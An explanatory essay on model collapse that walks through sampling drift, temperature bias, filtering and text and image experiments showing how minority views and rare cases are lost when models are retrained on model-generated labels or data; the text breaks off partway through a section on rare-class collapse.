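# Loss of rare cases and minority views when models are trained repeatedly on model-generated data

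## What is a distributional tail, and what does it mean to train in rounds?

Model collapse is a gradual loss of quality and variety in generative models, which produce text, images or other material resembling their training data, when developers repeatedly train new models on data made by earlier ones. Rare material tends to disappear first. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the idea to a wide public. The researchers were worried about the web, where language models write a growing part of what appears and developers gather training text, so each new model learns partly from the output of older ones.

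A similar loop could arise with people's value judgments instead of web text, and the rare material would then be the views that few people hold.

### A distribution and its tail

A distribution lists the possible outcomes of something and gives each outcome its share. Suppose a population disagrees about whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare the patient distress, with 88% holding one view, 10% a second and 2% a third. Those shares are the distribution of views on that question.

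The tail of a distribution is the set of cases that occur rarely. In the example, it contains the 10% and, further out, the 2%. The word comes from graphs of quantities like height, where the curve thins out toward the very short and the very tall. Views on lying to patients have no such order, so "tail" here just means "uncommon", and where it begins is a matter of convention. An uncommon view can be correct, and the people who hold it need not belong to a demographic minority. The 2% could be spread evenly across every age group, religion and region.

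Average scores are a poor measure of whether a model has a tail. Suppose 88% of a population holds one view, 10% a second and 2% a third. A model that always gave the majority view would agree with a randomly chosen person 88% of the time. A model that gave the three views in their true proportions would agree only about 78% of the time (0.88² + 0.10² + 0.02²), even though it represents the population accurately.

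### One round, and then another

A round is one cycle in which a model produces data and the next model trains on it. Many papers say "generation" instead.

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people the question about the doctor and gets 880, 100 and 20 answers for the three views. The developer trains a model on these answers, and the training goes perfectly, so the model gives the third view with a probability of exactly 2%. The developer then has the model produce 1,000 new answers. By chance, the batch might contain 884, 101 and 15. A second model trained only on this batch has no information about the original 20, so it learns a share of 1.5% for the third view. The number of third-view answers in its own batch of 1,000 will vary around 15, and could be 19 or 9. If a batch ever contains none, every later model that trains only on such output will lack the third view and be unable to recover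 it. Random variation of this kind tends to change the 2% share proportionally much more than the 88% share.

How far this goes depends on what the developer puts into the next training set. Under replacement, the next model sees only the newest model output, as in the example just given. Under mixing, the developer blends model output with human data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the blend as

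D_t = (1 − λ_t) D_0 + λ_t p_t

where D_0 is the distribution of the human data, p_t is the distribution that the model produces in round t, and λ_t is the fraction of the training set that comes from the model. Setting λ_t to 1 gives replacement. With λ_t at one half, and a model whose share for the third view has slipped to 1%, the next training set contains that view at 1.5%, which is halfway back to the truth. The human half may consist of old answers kept on file or of fresh human labels, that is, judgments newly collected from people in that round.

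Under accumulation, the developer keeps all the data, starting with the original 1,000 human answers, and adds 1,000 model answers each round. After nine additions, the dataset holds 10,000 answers. Only a tenth are human, but they still include all 20 from the people who held the third view. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, add a variant for developers whose computing budget does not grow with the dataset, in which all the data is kept but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. A sample of 1,000 from the 10,000 answers would contain, on average, two of the original 20.

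Which of these is realistic depends on the data. Kazdan and colleagues point out that people don't delete the internet's existing content after training a model, so for web text something like accumulation happens by default. But the owner of a private dataset of value judgments can quickly replace all of it, and may want to if the old labels look outdated or the new ones look cleaner.

### Early collapse, late collapse and rival definitions

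Shumailov and colleagues split model collapse into two stages. The model first begins to lose information about the tails, and in late collapse it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original, often with far less variation. In the running example, a model in early collapse still gives the first two views at about the right rates, but the third has dropped to half a percent or zero, and a model in late collapse gives practically the same answer every time.

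Later authors use "model collapse" in other ways, which causes confusion. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) went through 28 papers by hand and counted eight definitions. Several define it as a rise in error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit as the rounds go on. Others concern the shape of the distribution, such as variance that shrinks toward zero, tails that disappear, or "modes" (clusters of common cases) that vanish or merge. One concerns the appearance of material that the real data never contained, and another concerns how much a model gains from additional data.

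Two groups can therefore look at the same graph and disagree about whether collapse occurred. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator, trained on a growing stock of real and generated pictures, whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) presents the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because it defines collapse as error that grows without bound.

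A single paper can also shift between meanings. Schaeffer and colleagues find this in a preprint that Shumailov and colleagues released in 2023, the year before the *Nature* paper. In one of the preprint's proofs, a developer fits a bell curve to data, draws samples from it and fits a new curve to those samples, over and over. The variance shrinks to zero and the distance from the original curve grows without limit, but the drifting centre of the curve causes that growth, rather than the shrinking variance.

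Newer papers still define model collapse differently. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, count a model as collapsed when its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse as the final model ending up at least some fixed distance from the truth with a probability that approaches one.

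For someone who cares about the 2%, whether a model has collapsed depends on how collapse is defined. A model that had lost the third view completely could pass any test that counts only a large rise in average error as collapse, since at most two answers in a hundred would be affected. The definition that fits this problem is the disappearance of tails. Sceptics such as Schaeffer and colleagues think that developers can readily avoid several of the famous collapse scenarios, but still regard the threat to tails as real.

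### Two things that resemble model collapse

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot makes its answers less varied, even without repeated rounds. After the model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it on example answers, then rewards the kinds of answer that human or automated raters prefer. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this process in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released every intermediate version. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. After the full process, two lines of models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. On PRISM, a dataset that tests whether a model imposes one perspective on contested topics, one of the two lost 78%.

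Preference training explains only part of those figures. In the line with the 78% loss, most of the narrowing happened earlier, when the model was trained on worked examples written by two other models. A single pass of post-training can therefore include training on model output, so it is not cleanly separate from model collapse. That line's answers on PRISM still often contradicted one another, so less varied wording is not quite the same as fewer opinions. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) does attribute the narrowing to the preference step, specifically to the penalty that developers use to keep the model close to its starting point. In its analysis, this penalty makes the model overweight majority opinions.

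Mode collapse is an older term from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to make images that pass as real photographs, while a second learns to tell the two apart. Sometimes the first network produces little besides a handful of images that reliably pass. This can happen in a single training run on entirely real data. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also uses "mode collapse" for the narrowing of chatbots after preference training, and some papers on repeated training use it for lost clusters.

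All three processes could produce a model that gives only the 88% view, but they need different fixes. Adding human data to each round addresses model collapse, but it would not help an image generator trained only on real photographs.

### Reflective judgments and what they cost

A reflective judgment is what a person concludes after getting information, time to think or a chance to discuss the question, as opposed to a first reaction. The best-known way to collect a population's reflective judgments is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes a process in which a random sample of citizens answers a set of policy questions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. Average opinions often move substantially between the two polls. The 88, 10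 and 2 here stand for the shares in the second poll.

A developer has a good reason to prefer the second poll to the first. Preference training usually relies on quick ratings, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of these ratings express no settled preference, particularly about values. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

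Considered human views are slow and expensive to collect. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that a person takes under a minute to rate a chatbot answer, and about five times as long to talk through the reasons afterwards. Judgments that require serious research take far longer. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, which researches machine-assisted reasoning, gives a figure of up to five hours for a single label. Group discussion also requires bringing people together, even if only online. For *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues recruited 1,465 people for an experiment on policy discussions, and 1,173 finished in complete groups. Sessions averaged half an hour at $20 an hour, so each considered view on one policy cost about $10 in wages. The study covered three policies with an average of about 390 people each, so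 a view held by 2% of participants would appear about eight times per policy.

### The label loop

An obvious way to reduce the number of slow judgments people must make is to have a model predict them. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and training a model on both to predict the slow ones. Their questions were factual, asking for rough numerical estimates or whether politicians' statements were true. They considered their dataset poorly suited to testing the method, partly because they could hardly distinguish differences between people from noise. But the idea also applies to values. A predicted reflective label is a model's estimate of someone's reflective judgment, used as training data in place of that judgment.

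Once a developer has such labels, a loop is easy to build:

1. The developer collects reflective judgments from a limited number of people on a limited set of questions.
2. The developer trains a predictor on them. Given a question, and perhaps a description of a person, it estimates what that person would conclude after reflection.
3. The predictor labels new questions that nobody has reflected on.
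4. The developer trains the next predictor on those labels, and returns to the third step with it.

This is a label loop, because the questions come from outside and only the labels come from the previous model. This loop can also use replacement, mixing or accumulation, depending on whether the human reflections from the first step stay in the training set and whether anyone collects more.

Parts of the loop already exist. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 30 people reflect in dialogue with a language model on questions such as what counts as respectful behaviour. A second language model then used each person's dialogue to judge new cases. This comes close to the first three steps, but each participant got a separate judge, so nobody's view had to compete with a majority. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language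 model play customers who rated a shopping assistant after seeing how the purchase turned out, and used these simulated ratings as the training signal. The repetition appears in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), where a model that judges answers about images trains over several iterations on its own judgments. It keeps only the judgments that match an answer already presumed correct, a check that isn't available for contested value questions.

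None of these projects runs all four steps over several rounds on value questions. There is a clear incentive to try, since *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) lists speed, scale and cost as the appeal of simulated respondents. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) already fine-tunes models to stand in for particular people, but in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated discussion did not reproduce a real panel's changes of opinion.

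Suppose a developer runs the loop five times on questions like the one about the doctor, and real people who considered the questions afresh would still split 88%, 10% and 2%. Would the fifth predictor's labels still assign the second view to about 10% of people and the third to about 2%, or would one or both views have become rarer or disappeared?

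## Why do rare cases disappear first?

Over five rounds of a label loop, the 2% view on lying to a dying patient could shrink for several reasons, some of which act much faster than others. Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. The first is the finite sample, since a batch of 1,000 answers rarely matches its source distribution exactly. The second is limited expressiveness, where the model is too simple to represent the data, however much of it there is. The third is imperfect learning, where the model could represent the data but the training procedure doesn't get it to do so. They regard finite samples as the main cause and the other two as secondary. When rare views disappear quickly from a large dataset, however, the other two probably matter more than finite samples.

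### Loss by chance alone

Suppose again that learning is perfect and that the developer uses full replacement, with M answers per round. A single answer fails to express a view with share q with probability 1 − q, so the whole batch misses that view with probability

(1 − q)^M

Without fresh human labels, such a loss is permanent.

The number of answers expressing a view varies by chance in every round. If a round has M answers and each expresses the view with probability q, the number averages Mq, with a standard deviation of √(Mq(1 − q)). With 1,000 answers, the 88% view gets 880, give or take 10, and the 2% view gets 20, give or take 4 or 5. In a typical round, the common view changes by about 1% of its size, while the rare view, which is already much closer to zero, changes by more than a fifth.

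If a view has share q, it gets Mq of the next round's M answers on average, so its expected share stays at q after any number of rounds. The process therefore doesn't favour the majority, but a rare view will still almost certainly disappear in the end.

The process is an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that its next state depends only on the present one and that it can enter some states but never leave them. Each state is a way to split M answers among the views, and the process can't leave a split in which all M answers agree. From every other split there is some chance, however small, that the next batch will be unanimous, so sooner or later this happens. A view's share is then either 0 or 1. Since its expected share is still q, the view takes over with probability q and vanishes with probability 1 − q. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this for a simple model of next-word prediction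 in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*. In the running example, the 2% view has a 98% chance of eventually vanishing, and even the majority view has a 12% chance.

The same paper also derives how quickly variety shrinks, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ. At the start this chance is 1 − (0.88² + 0.10² + 0.02²), or about 21.5%. Now pick two answers at random from a batch of M, putting the first back before picking the second. With probability 1/M both picks land on the same answer, which can't differ from itself. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the previous model, and they differ as often as any two of its answers do. So if D_t is the expected chance of a difference after t rounds,

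D_t = (1 − 1/M)^t D_0

With M at 1,000, variety falls by 0.1% per round and halves in about 690 rounds. Seddik and colleagues prove bounds that put the average time to reach unanimity in this example between about 320 and 215,000 rounds. Their simulations suggest that the average grows roughly in proportion to M, which would place it toward the lower end of that range.

Population geneticists know this process as the Wright–Fisher model. In its simplest form, each member of a new generation copies a gene variant from a randomly chosen member of the previous one, and the population stays the same size. Variants vanish even though nothing selects against them. Geneticists call this genetic drift, and "sampling drift" is the same thing in model training. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves that repeated training with full replacement is exactly this model when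 the items are single words drawn independently. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) also equates the two and compares the loss to rare surnames dying out in small villages.

### How slow is sampling drift?

In a single round, a batch of 100 answers has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of missing a view that appears in 2% of answers. For a batch of 1,000, the chance is about two in a billion. A view expected to appear once in a batch has a 37% chance of being absent, and Riis notes that this figure is nearly the same for any large batch.

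Over several rounds the risk builds up, because the share can wander downward before it hits zero. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give a formula for this. If c answers in the original data express a view, the chance that the view has disappeared by round k is about

exp(−c g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k)

This is close to exact for rare views. The factor g_k falls roughly like 2/k, so after many rounds the chance is near exp(−2c/k). Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, arrive at that simpler expression by another route, treating the share as a quantity that jitters continuously. For the 2% view, the two formulas give the following chances of loss:

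| Answers per round | By round 1 | By round 5 | By round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 53% | over 90% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.2% | about 45% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | almost zero | under 0.1% |

How long a view survives drift depends more on the number of answers that express it than on its share of the data. A view expressed in 2% of 1,000 answers and one expressed in 0.2% of 10,000 both start with 20 answers, and drift takes about equally long to remove either. Suresh and colleagues find that the time to forget an item grows roughly in proportion to its original count.

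Drift can therefore do a lot of damage even in a big dataset. Riis took the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, fitted a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, and replaced the whole text with the model's output for 12 rounds. Between 53% and 59% of the vocabulary disappeared, although the Doyle collection alone runs to about four million words. Many words in any long text occur only once or twice, so a huge total doesn't protect them. Around 80% of three-word sequences disappeared, since a combination is usually rarer than its parts. By the same logic, an unusual argument for a minority position would tend to disappear before the position itself.

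Benati and colleagues calculated how long it takes for the first outcome to disappear. In one simulation with 100 possible outcomes and a million draws per round, this took about 46 rounds on average, close to their prediction. They also trained a small neural network repeatedly on its own output, with sequences built from 30 possible states and 100,000 samples per round. Across 100 repetitions, the first state vanished after about 310 rounds on average, and the spread of those times matched the formula for pure drift. This suggests that the perfect learner is a fair approximation, at least for a small network on a simple task.

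For value judgments, the relevant M may be much smaller than the dataset. Seddik and colleagues point out that a language model learns what follows each context from the examples of that context, which can be few even in a large corpus. Similarly, a million labels spread over 10,000 questions give only 100 labels per question, as in the top row of the table. A predictor that learned from similar questions together would be less prone to losing rare answers, because it would in effect pool the labels.

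Drift could plausibly remove the 2% view within five rounds if each question had only about 100 labels. With 1,000 or more labels, it almost never would, and it would have little effect on the 10% view. If a view disappears that fast from a large dataset, some systematic bias must be reducing its share.

### Judgments on a scale

Some judgments are ordered, such as ratings of how acceptable a lie is, and a model might represent the population's ratings with a bell curve, or Gaussian. Shumailov and colleagues study the loop described earlier, in which such a curve is repeatedly fitted and resampled. They prove that if each round uses the same number of samples and the standard unbiased formulas for mean and variance, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The expected squared distance from the original distribution also grows without limit, where distance is based on how far probability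 must move to turn one distribution into the other. These results hold even if the original data are not bell-shaped.

A shrinking variance affects the tails first. Suppose the standard deviation has fallen by 20%. The share of ratings within one original standard deviation of the centre rises from 68% to 79%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from 0.27% to less than 0.02%, which makes those ratings about 15 times rarer.

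The theorem seems paradoxical at first because the variance goes to zero even though each estimate of it is unbiased, which keeps the expected variance the same from one round to the next.

Changes in variance multiply from round to round. Suppose each round either raises the variance by half or cuts it by half, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one cut leave the variance at 0.75 of its starting value (1.5 × 0.5), and a further pair leaves it at 0.56. In a run with about as many rises as cuts, the variance therefore shrinks toward zero. The average across runs stays the same because a few runs get far more rises than cuts and end up with enormous variances. With a large sample, each step is much smaller than in this example, but the arithmetic is the same.

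*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* tests this with 10,000 simulated runs, each starting from a variance of 1 and using 100 samples per round. The variance had dropped to 0.05 or below in about 10% of runs by round 100 and in over 70% by round 500, though the largest variance at round 500 was above 10,000. Since a developer normally gets only one run, the typical outcome is a better guide than the average.

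The growth in distance caused by the drifting centre is also an average across runs. Suresh and colleagues show that in any single run the centre eventually settles, because the size of each step it takes depends on the current spread, and as the spread shrinks, the steps shrink too.

They also give a rate for the loss of spread. If σ_0 is the original standard deviation, the probability that the standard deviation is still above some value ε after k rounds is at most

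(σ_0/ε) exp(−k/(4M − 1))

The number of rounds needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to M. With M = 1,000 samples per round, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that the standard deviation has fallen to a tenth of its original value by about round 21,000. This is an upper limit, so the drop can happen much sooner. Still, nobody expects to train a model thousands of times in a row, and five rounds of drift at this sample size would barely change the standard deviation.

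### Biases that push the same way every round

A systematic bias shifts the share of a case or view in a consistent direction, and drawing a larger batch usually doesn't remove it. Repeating the whole loop from the same starting data would help distinguish bias from random drift. Under drift alone, a view that starts at 2% would grow in some runs and shrink in others, but its average across runs would stay at 2%. A bias against the view would lower that average. Rewarding some outputs and discarding others is one such bias, but several others don't involve rewards.

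Many losses of rare cases come from decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into actual output. Developers often lower a setting called temperature to make text more coherent. At a temperature of 1, the output follows the model's probabilities. At a temperature of T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Values below 1 make likely outputs more likely and rare ones less likely.

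Suppose the developer samples views at a temperature of 0.8, and each new model learns the resulting shares perfectly. One round changes shares of 88%, 10% and 2% to 93%, 6.1% and 0.8%. After five rounds, the majority view has 99.87%, the 10% view has 0.13%, and the 2% view has about 0.001%, or one answer in 100,000. These figures leave out sampling noise, so they apply to a dataset of any size. At a temperature of 1, with 1,000 answers per round, sampling noise alone would remove the 2% view within five rounds only about once in 500 attempts.

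*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this result. If the model is powerful enough and training is close to perfect, low-temperature sampling in a closed loop leads to a single output dominating, from almost any starting point. High temperatures push outputs toward equal shares, which would also be wrong for the doctor question because a view that 2% of people hold would end up with a third of the answers.

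Other decoding methods remove rare outputs more abruptly. One common form of truncation keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, and drops the rest. Applied directly to the three views, it would keep the 88% and 10% views and delete the 2% view in one round. Language models apply such rules word by word, so they don't cut off whole opinions as cleanly, but they still remove the least likely continuations first.

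Beam search is another example. At each step the software keeps a few of the most probable partial texts, and at the end it typically returns the most probable one. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search with five candidates at each step to generate the training text for their language-model experiment. The experiment therefore combines sampling drift with a strong decoding bias, so it can't show how much damage drift would do alone.

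In image generators, raising a setting called the guidance scale ties a picture more closely to its prompt and reduces variety, much as lowering the temperature does. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, varied a dozen settings while repeatedly fine-tuning an image generator on its own pictures, and found that the guidance scale had the largest effect on how fast quality fell. They explain this with a model of selective breeding in which each round cuts off part of the range and keeps the rest. If the cuts are uneven, the average moves steadily in one direction while the variance settles at a stable level. Similarly, removing one extreme from a range of opinions would shift the apparent average view as well as silence the people at that end.

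Limited expressiveness can erase rare cases in one round of training. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data that comes from two. Suppose 98% of ratings cluster around 0 and 2% around 10, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting single curve has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. In the real data almost 2% of ratings lie above 8, but the fitted curve puts only about three in a million there. It also places 5% of ratings between 3 and 7, where there were hardly any. The model therefore replaces a small group of people who hold a firm minority view with a larger group of moderates, most of whom do not exist in the real data. Even infinite data would not prevent this. If there is no other error, though, the loss happens only in the first round, because later rounds train on data that does follow a single bell curve.

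Small biases matter mainly because they accumulate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes repeated training as a random walk in which unbiased errors partly cancel, while biased errors add up. In its example of estimating a mean, a developer can keep an unbiased estimate near the truth by letting the sample grow slightly faster than the round number, so that round 100 uses somewhat more than 100 times the original sample. If every round has a small bias, the sample has to grow faster than the square of the round number, even though the bias shrinks as the sample gets larger.

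Imperfect learning can slow or speed up the loss of variety. Gilestro compared several small trained networks with pure drift and found that networks generating sequences smoothed the distribution. They gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image network instead concentrated on its most common outputs, going from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one within 15 rounds. Smoothing means that a view missing from one batch can return in the next, contrary to the assumption behind the absorbing chain. But the probability a smoothing network assigns to a view may not match how common that view is among people. Gilestro warns that such a network can retain every kind of item in the wrong proportions, so a count of surviving views would overstate how well it preserves them.

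## What have experiments with text and images shown?

The best-known experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used small models and in most cases replaced all the training data with model-generated data each round. They showed clear damage within about ten rounds. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 more often kept some human data in the training data and tracked more closely which rare cases disappeared.

### Text became more predictable and also stranger

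Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, small even for its time, in the experiment that made model collapse famous. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then produced a likely 64-token continuation of each block. They trained the next model on these continuations, which together formed a dataset as large as the original. They continued this process for nine rounds and ran the whole chain five times.

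In one experiment, the language model OPT-125m trained on Wikipedia articles, and each later model trained only on its predecessor's output. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it had to pick the next token from 34 equally likely ones. On human-written test articles, OPT-125m scored 115 before it trained on Wikipedia and 34 afterwards. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in the later models, so they had lost a good part of what the first one learned, but not all of it. In a second version, every round included a random 10% of the original text, and perplexity rose only slightly. That version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the 10% may not explain the whole difference.

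The researchers then used the first model, which had trained on real articles, to score the text that later models produced. The first model rated more and more of this text as very likely. But the later models also produced a growing tail of text that the first model would almost never have written.

These two changes have different causes. The bunching comes largely from beam search, which returns the most probable continuations, so each new dataset contains fewer unusual passages than the model could have produced. The new tail comes from accumulated errors. If a model assigns slightly too much probability to an odd phrase and then outputs it, the next model learns the phrase as normal text and adds errors of its own. For one prompt in the paper, about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled passage about revival architecture. By the fifth round the continuation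 was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

So a model can produce many rare outputs even after it has lost the rare cases in the human data. If someone checked only whether a model still gave unusual answers about lying to a dying patient, they could mistake this kind of noise for the 2% view.

Much of the later models' output consisted of repeated phrases, so the researchers tested whether repetition was the problem. They penalised it during generation, but the models then produced worse continuations. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the models were at least as prone to collapse as before.

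The main version of this experiment is a harsh test because it uses a very small model, a decoding method that favours likely text, and no human text in later training sets. It is mild in one way, because the prompts in every round came from the human-written articles, much as the questions in a label loop come from outside the loop. The continuations still went off topic.

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety more directly. They used a somewhat larger model, OPT-350M, and trained a chain of six models on each of three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. The first model in each chain trained on human text, and each later one only on its predecessor's output. One of their measures is the percentage of three-word sequences in a sample of text that are distinct:

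| Task | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Stories | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

For stories, 26 of the 32 points were lost in a single round of learning and decoding, before any model had trained on model output. News summaries lost more in the later rounds, and they also had by far the strictest decoding, with a temperature of 0.3 and only the most likely words allowed. This is the pattern expected from the arithmetic of repeated low-temperature sampling, but the tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that decoding was responsible.

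Variety in sentence structure fell by about half between the first and sixth models for both stories and news. For abstracts, it rose and then fell, ending slightly above the first model's level.

Variety in meaning hardly changed. Guo and colleagues measured it by converting sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and taking the average distance between pairs. For stories, the score was 43.7 for the human text, 41.4 for the first model and 42.5 for the sixth. They conclude that training on model output affects the form of language more than its content, although the sentences fitted together less and less well.

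This is mildly reassuring about opinions, but an average over pairs is poorly suited to detecting the loss of a minority view. If 2% of the texts express a rare view, only about 4% of pairs include one of them, so the average might barely change even if those texts disappeared completely.

### Good quality can hide falling variety

Image experiments separate quality from variety more clearly than text experiments do. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) measured quality as precision, roughly the share of generated images that could pass for real ones, and variety as recall, roughly the share of the real images' range that the generator still covers. Unlike the language-model researchers, they trained every model from scratch. One chain of models produced photographs of faces and another produced handwritten digits.

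When each model was trained only on images from the previous model, with unbiased sampling, both precision (image quality) and recall (variety) fell. Faint cross-hatched marks in the first face generator's pictures grew stronger each round until they covered the faces. By round ten, the generated digits were illegible.

The researchers repeated the experiment with settings that favour typical, clean-looking images, as developers often do in practice. Precision held steady or improved, but recall fell faster than before. The digits stayed readable while their variety shrank toward a single way of writing each one. Each image would have looked fine on its own, so the loss of variety is visible only when someone compares a whole batch with the original data.

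Developers often discard bad outputs to prevent degradation, but this can make the loss of variety worse. When Guo and colleagues removed the 20% of generated stories that an automatic checker rated least acceptable as English in one run of the story task, variety fell considerably faster. They attribute this to quality filters tending to select common, less inventive text.

A filter can also fail because the people who apply it have seen only part of the real data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital that can't pool patient records with other hospitals. It judges generated records by how closely they match those of its own patients, so it may discard a realistic record of a condition it has never treated.

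In a simplified model, filtering generated data provably eliminates variety over time, even when each new batch is added to the original data instead of replacing it. The proof assumes that the data follows a bell curve and that the filter always keeps the samples nearest to one fixed target. Without a filter, each new batch is about as spread out as the pool it came from, so the pool's spread settles at a stable level. With the filter, every batch is narrower than the pool. The original data stays in the pool but makes up an ever smaller part of it, and the variance approaches zero, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

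The experimental results are more mixed. The researchers trained image generators for ten rounds, keeping a quarter of the generated images each time. The filters compared generated images with a reference, which was a skewed slice of the real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of vehicles and animals, random selection ended with a recall of 0.48, and three standard filters ended between 0.35 and 0.47. On STL-10, a similar set, the filters did as well as random selection or slightly better. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, their recall was between 0.46 and 0.51, compared with 0.28 for random selection. A narrow reference can clearly do harm, but within ten rounds it did so only on CIFAR-10. When several data holders built a shared reference without exchanging their raw images, recall was higher than under random selection on all three datasets.

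### What averages conceal about small groups

Average accuracy barely changes when a model starts to fail a small group, just as it would barely change if the model lost the 2% view. Two other effects can hide the failure completely. If the developer draws the test set from generated data and the generator no longer produces the group, the test doesn't measure accuracy for that group. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) also describes how people whom a model serves badly may stop using it. They then supply less of the next round's data, and average satisfaction among the remaining users can even rise.

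Wyllie and colleagues ran chains of image generators and classifiers in which each model learned at least partly from its predecessor's output. The generators' output shifted toward the majority group. In the most extreme case they report, on the CelebA dataset, models trained on both generated images and predicted labels from earlier models. Accuracy fell by 15%, and the minority group disappeared from the data. That drop would probably alarm a developer, but they couldn't tell from accuracy alone that one group had vanished.

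*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gives a clearer example of an average that hides a loss. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on about 28,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated itself. In one version, the first 30 tokens of each biography came from a human-written one, and the model generated the rest.

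After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared its accuracy for men and women. They squared these differences and averaged them to get a gap score, which is zero if the model is equally accurate for men and women in every profession.

The gap rose from 13.2 to 20.4 by the fourth round and was 19.4 after the fifth. The model became considerably less even-handed even though its overall accuracy rose from 80.1% at the start to 81.9% in the fourth round. The difference moved further in women's favour for nurses and further in men's favour for professors. Male nurses are uncommon within their profession, so this resembles the loss of rare cases inside each category.

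Proskurina and colleagues also argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. Their evidence is mixed. They cite an improvement in perplexity from 16.1 to 10.6, but they computed it on each round's own training text, so the improvement mainly means that model-made biographies are easier to predict than human ones. It doesn't contradict the rise in perplexity that Shumailov and colleagues found on human text. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42% to 32%, mostly before the largest jump in the gap.

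Other versions of the experiment support the claim better. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model each round, the gap reached 17.5 after one round while the MMLU score stayed the same. But the gap later fell to 14.2 and then rose to 18.3, so differences of a few points may be noise.

In another version, the model continued training on biographies that it wrote after being given three human examples. The gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and ended at 13.5, almost where it began. By then the MMLU score was about 25%, the score expected from guessing on a test with four options per question. The gap may have narrowed partly because the model had got worse for everyone, so a smaller gap between groups is not always an improvement.

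### A rare class can keep its share and lose its core

An experiment with image generators suggests that counting how often each category appears may not be a sufficient safeguard. In the running example, a developer using this safeguard would check after every round that about 2% of answers still express the third view.

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) used small greyscale pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one. In the main run, bags made up 20% of the real images. Each round's training set had 128 images, 72 of them newly sampled real ones and 56 generated by the previous model. Before adding the generated images to the training set, the researchers added random noise to the compact codes that the generator turns into pictures.

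A fixed classifier sorted the images and scored how clearly each one was a bag. The researchers called a bag typical if its score was at least the median for real bags. By this definition, typical bags made up about 10% of the real images.

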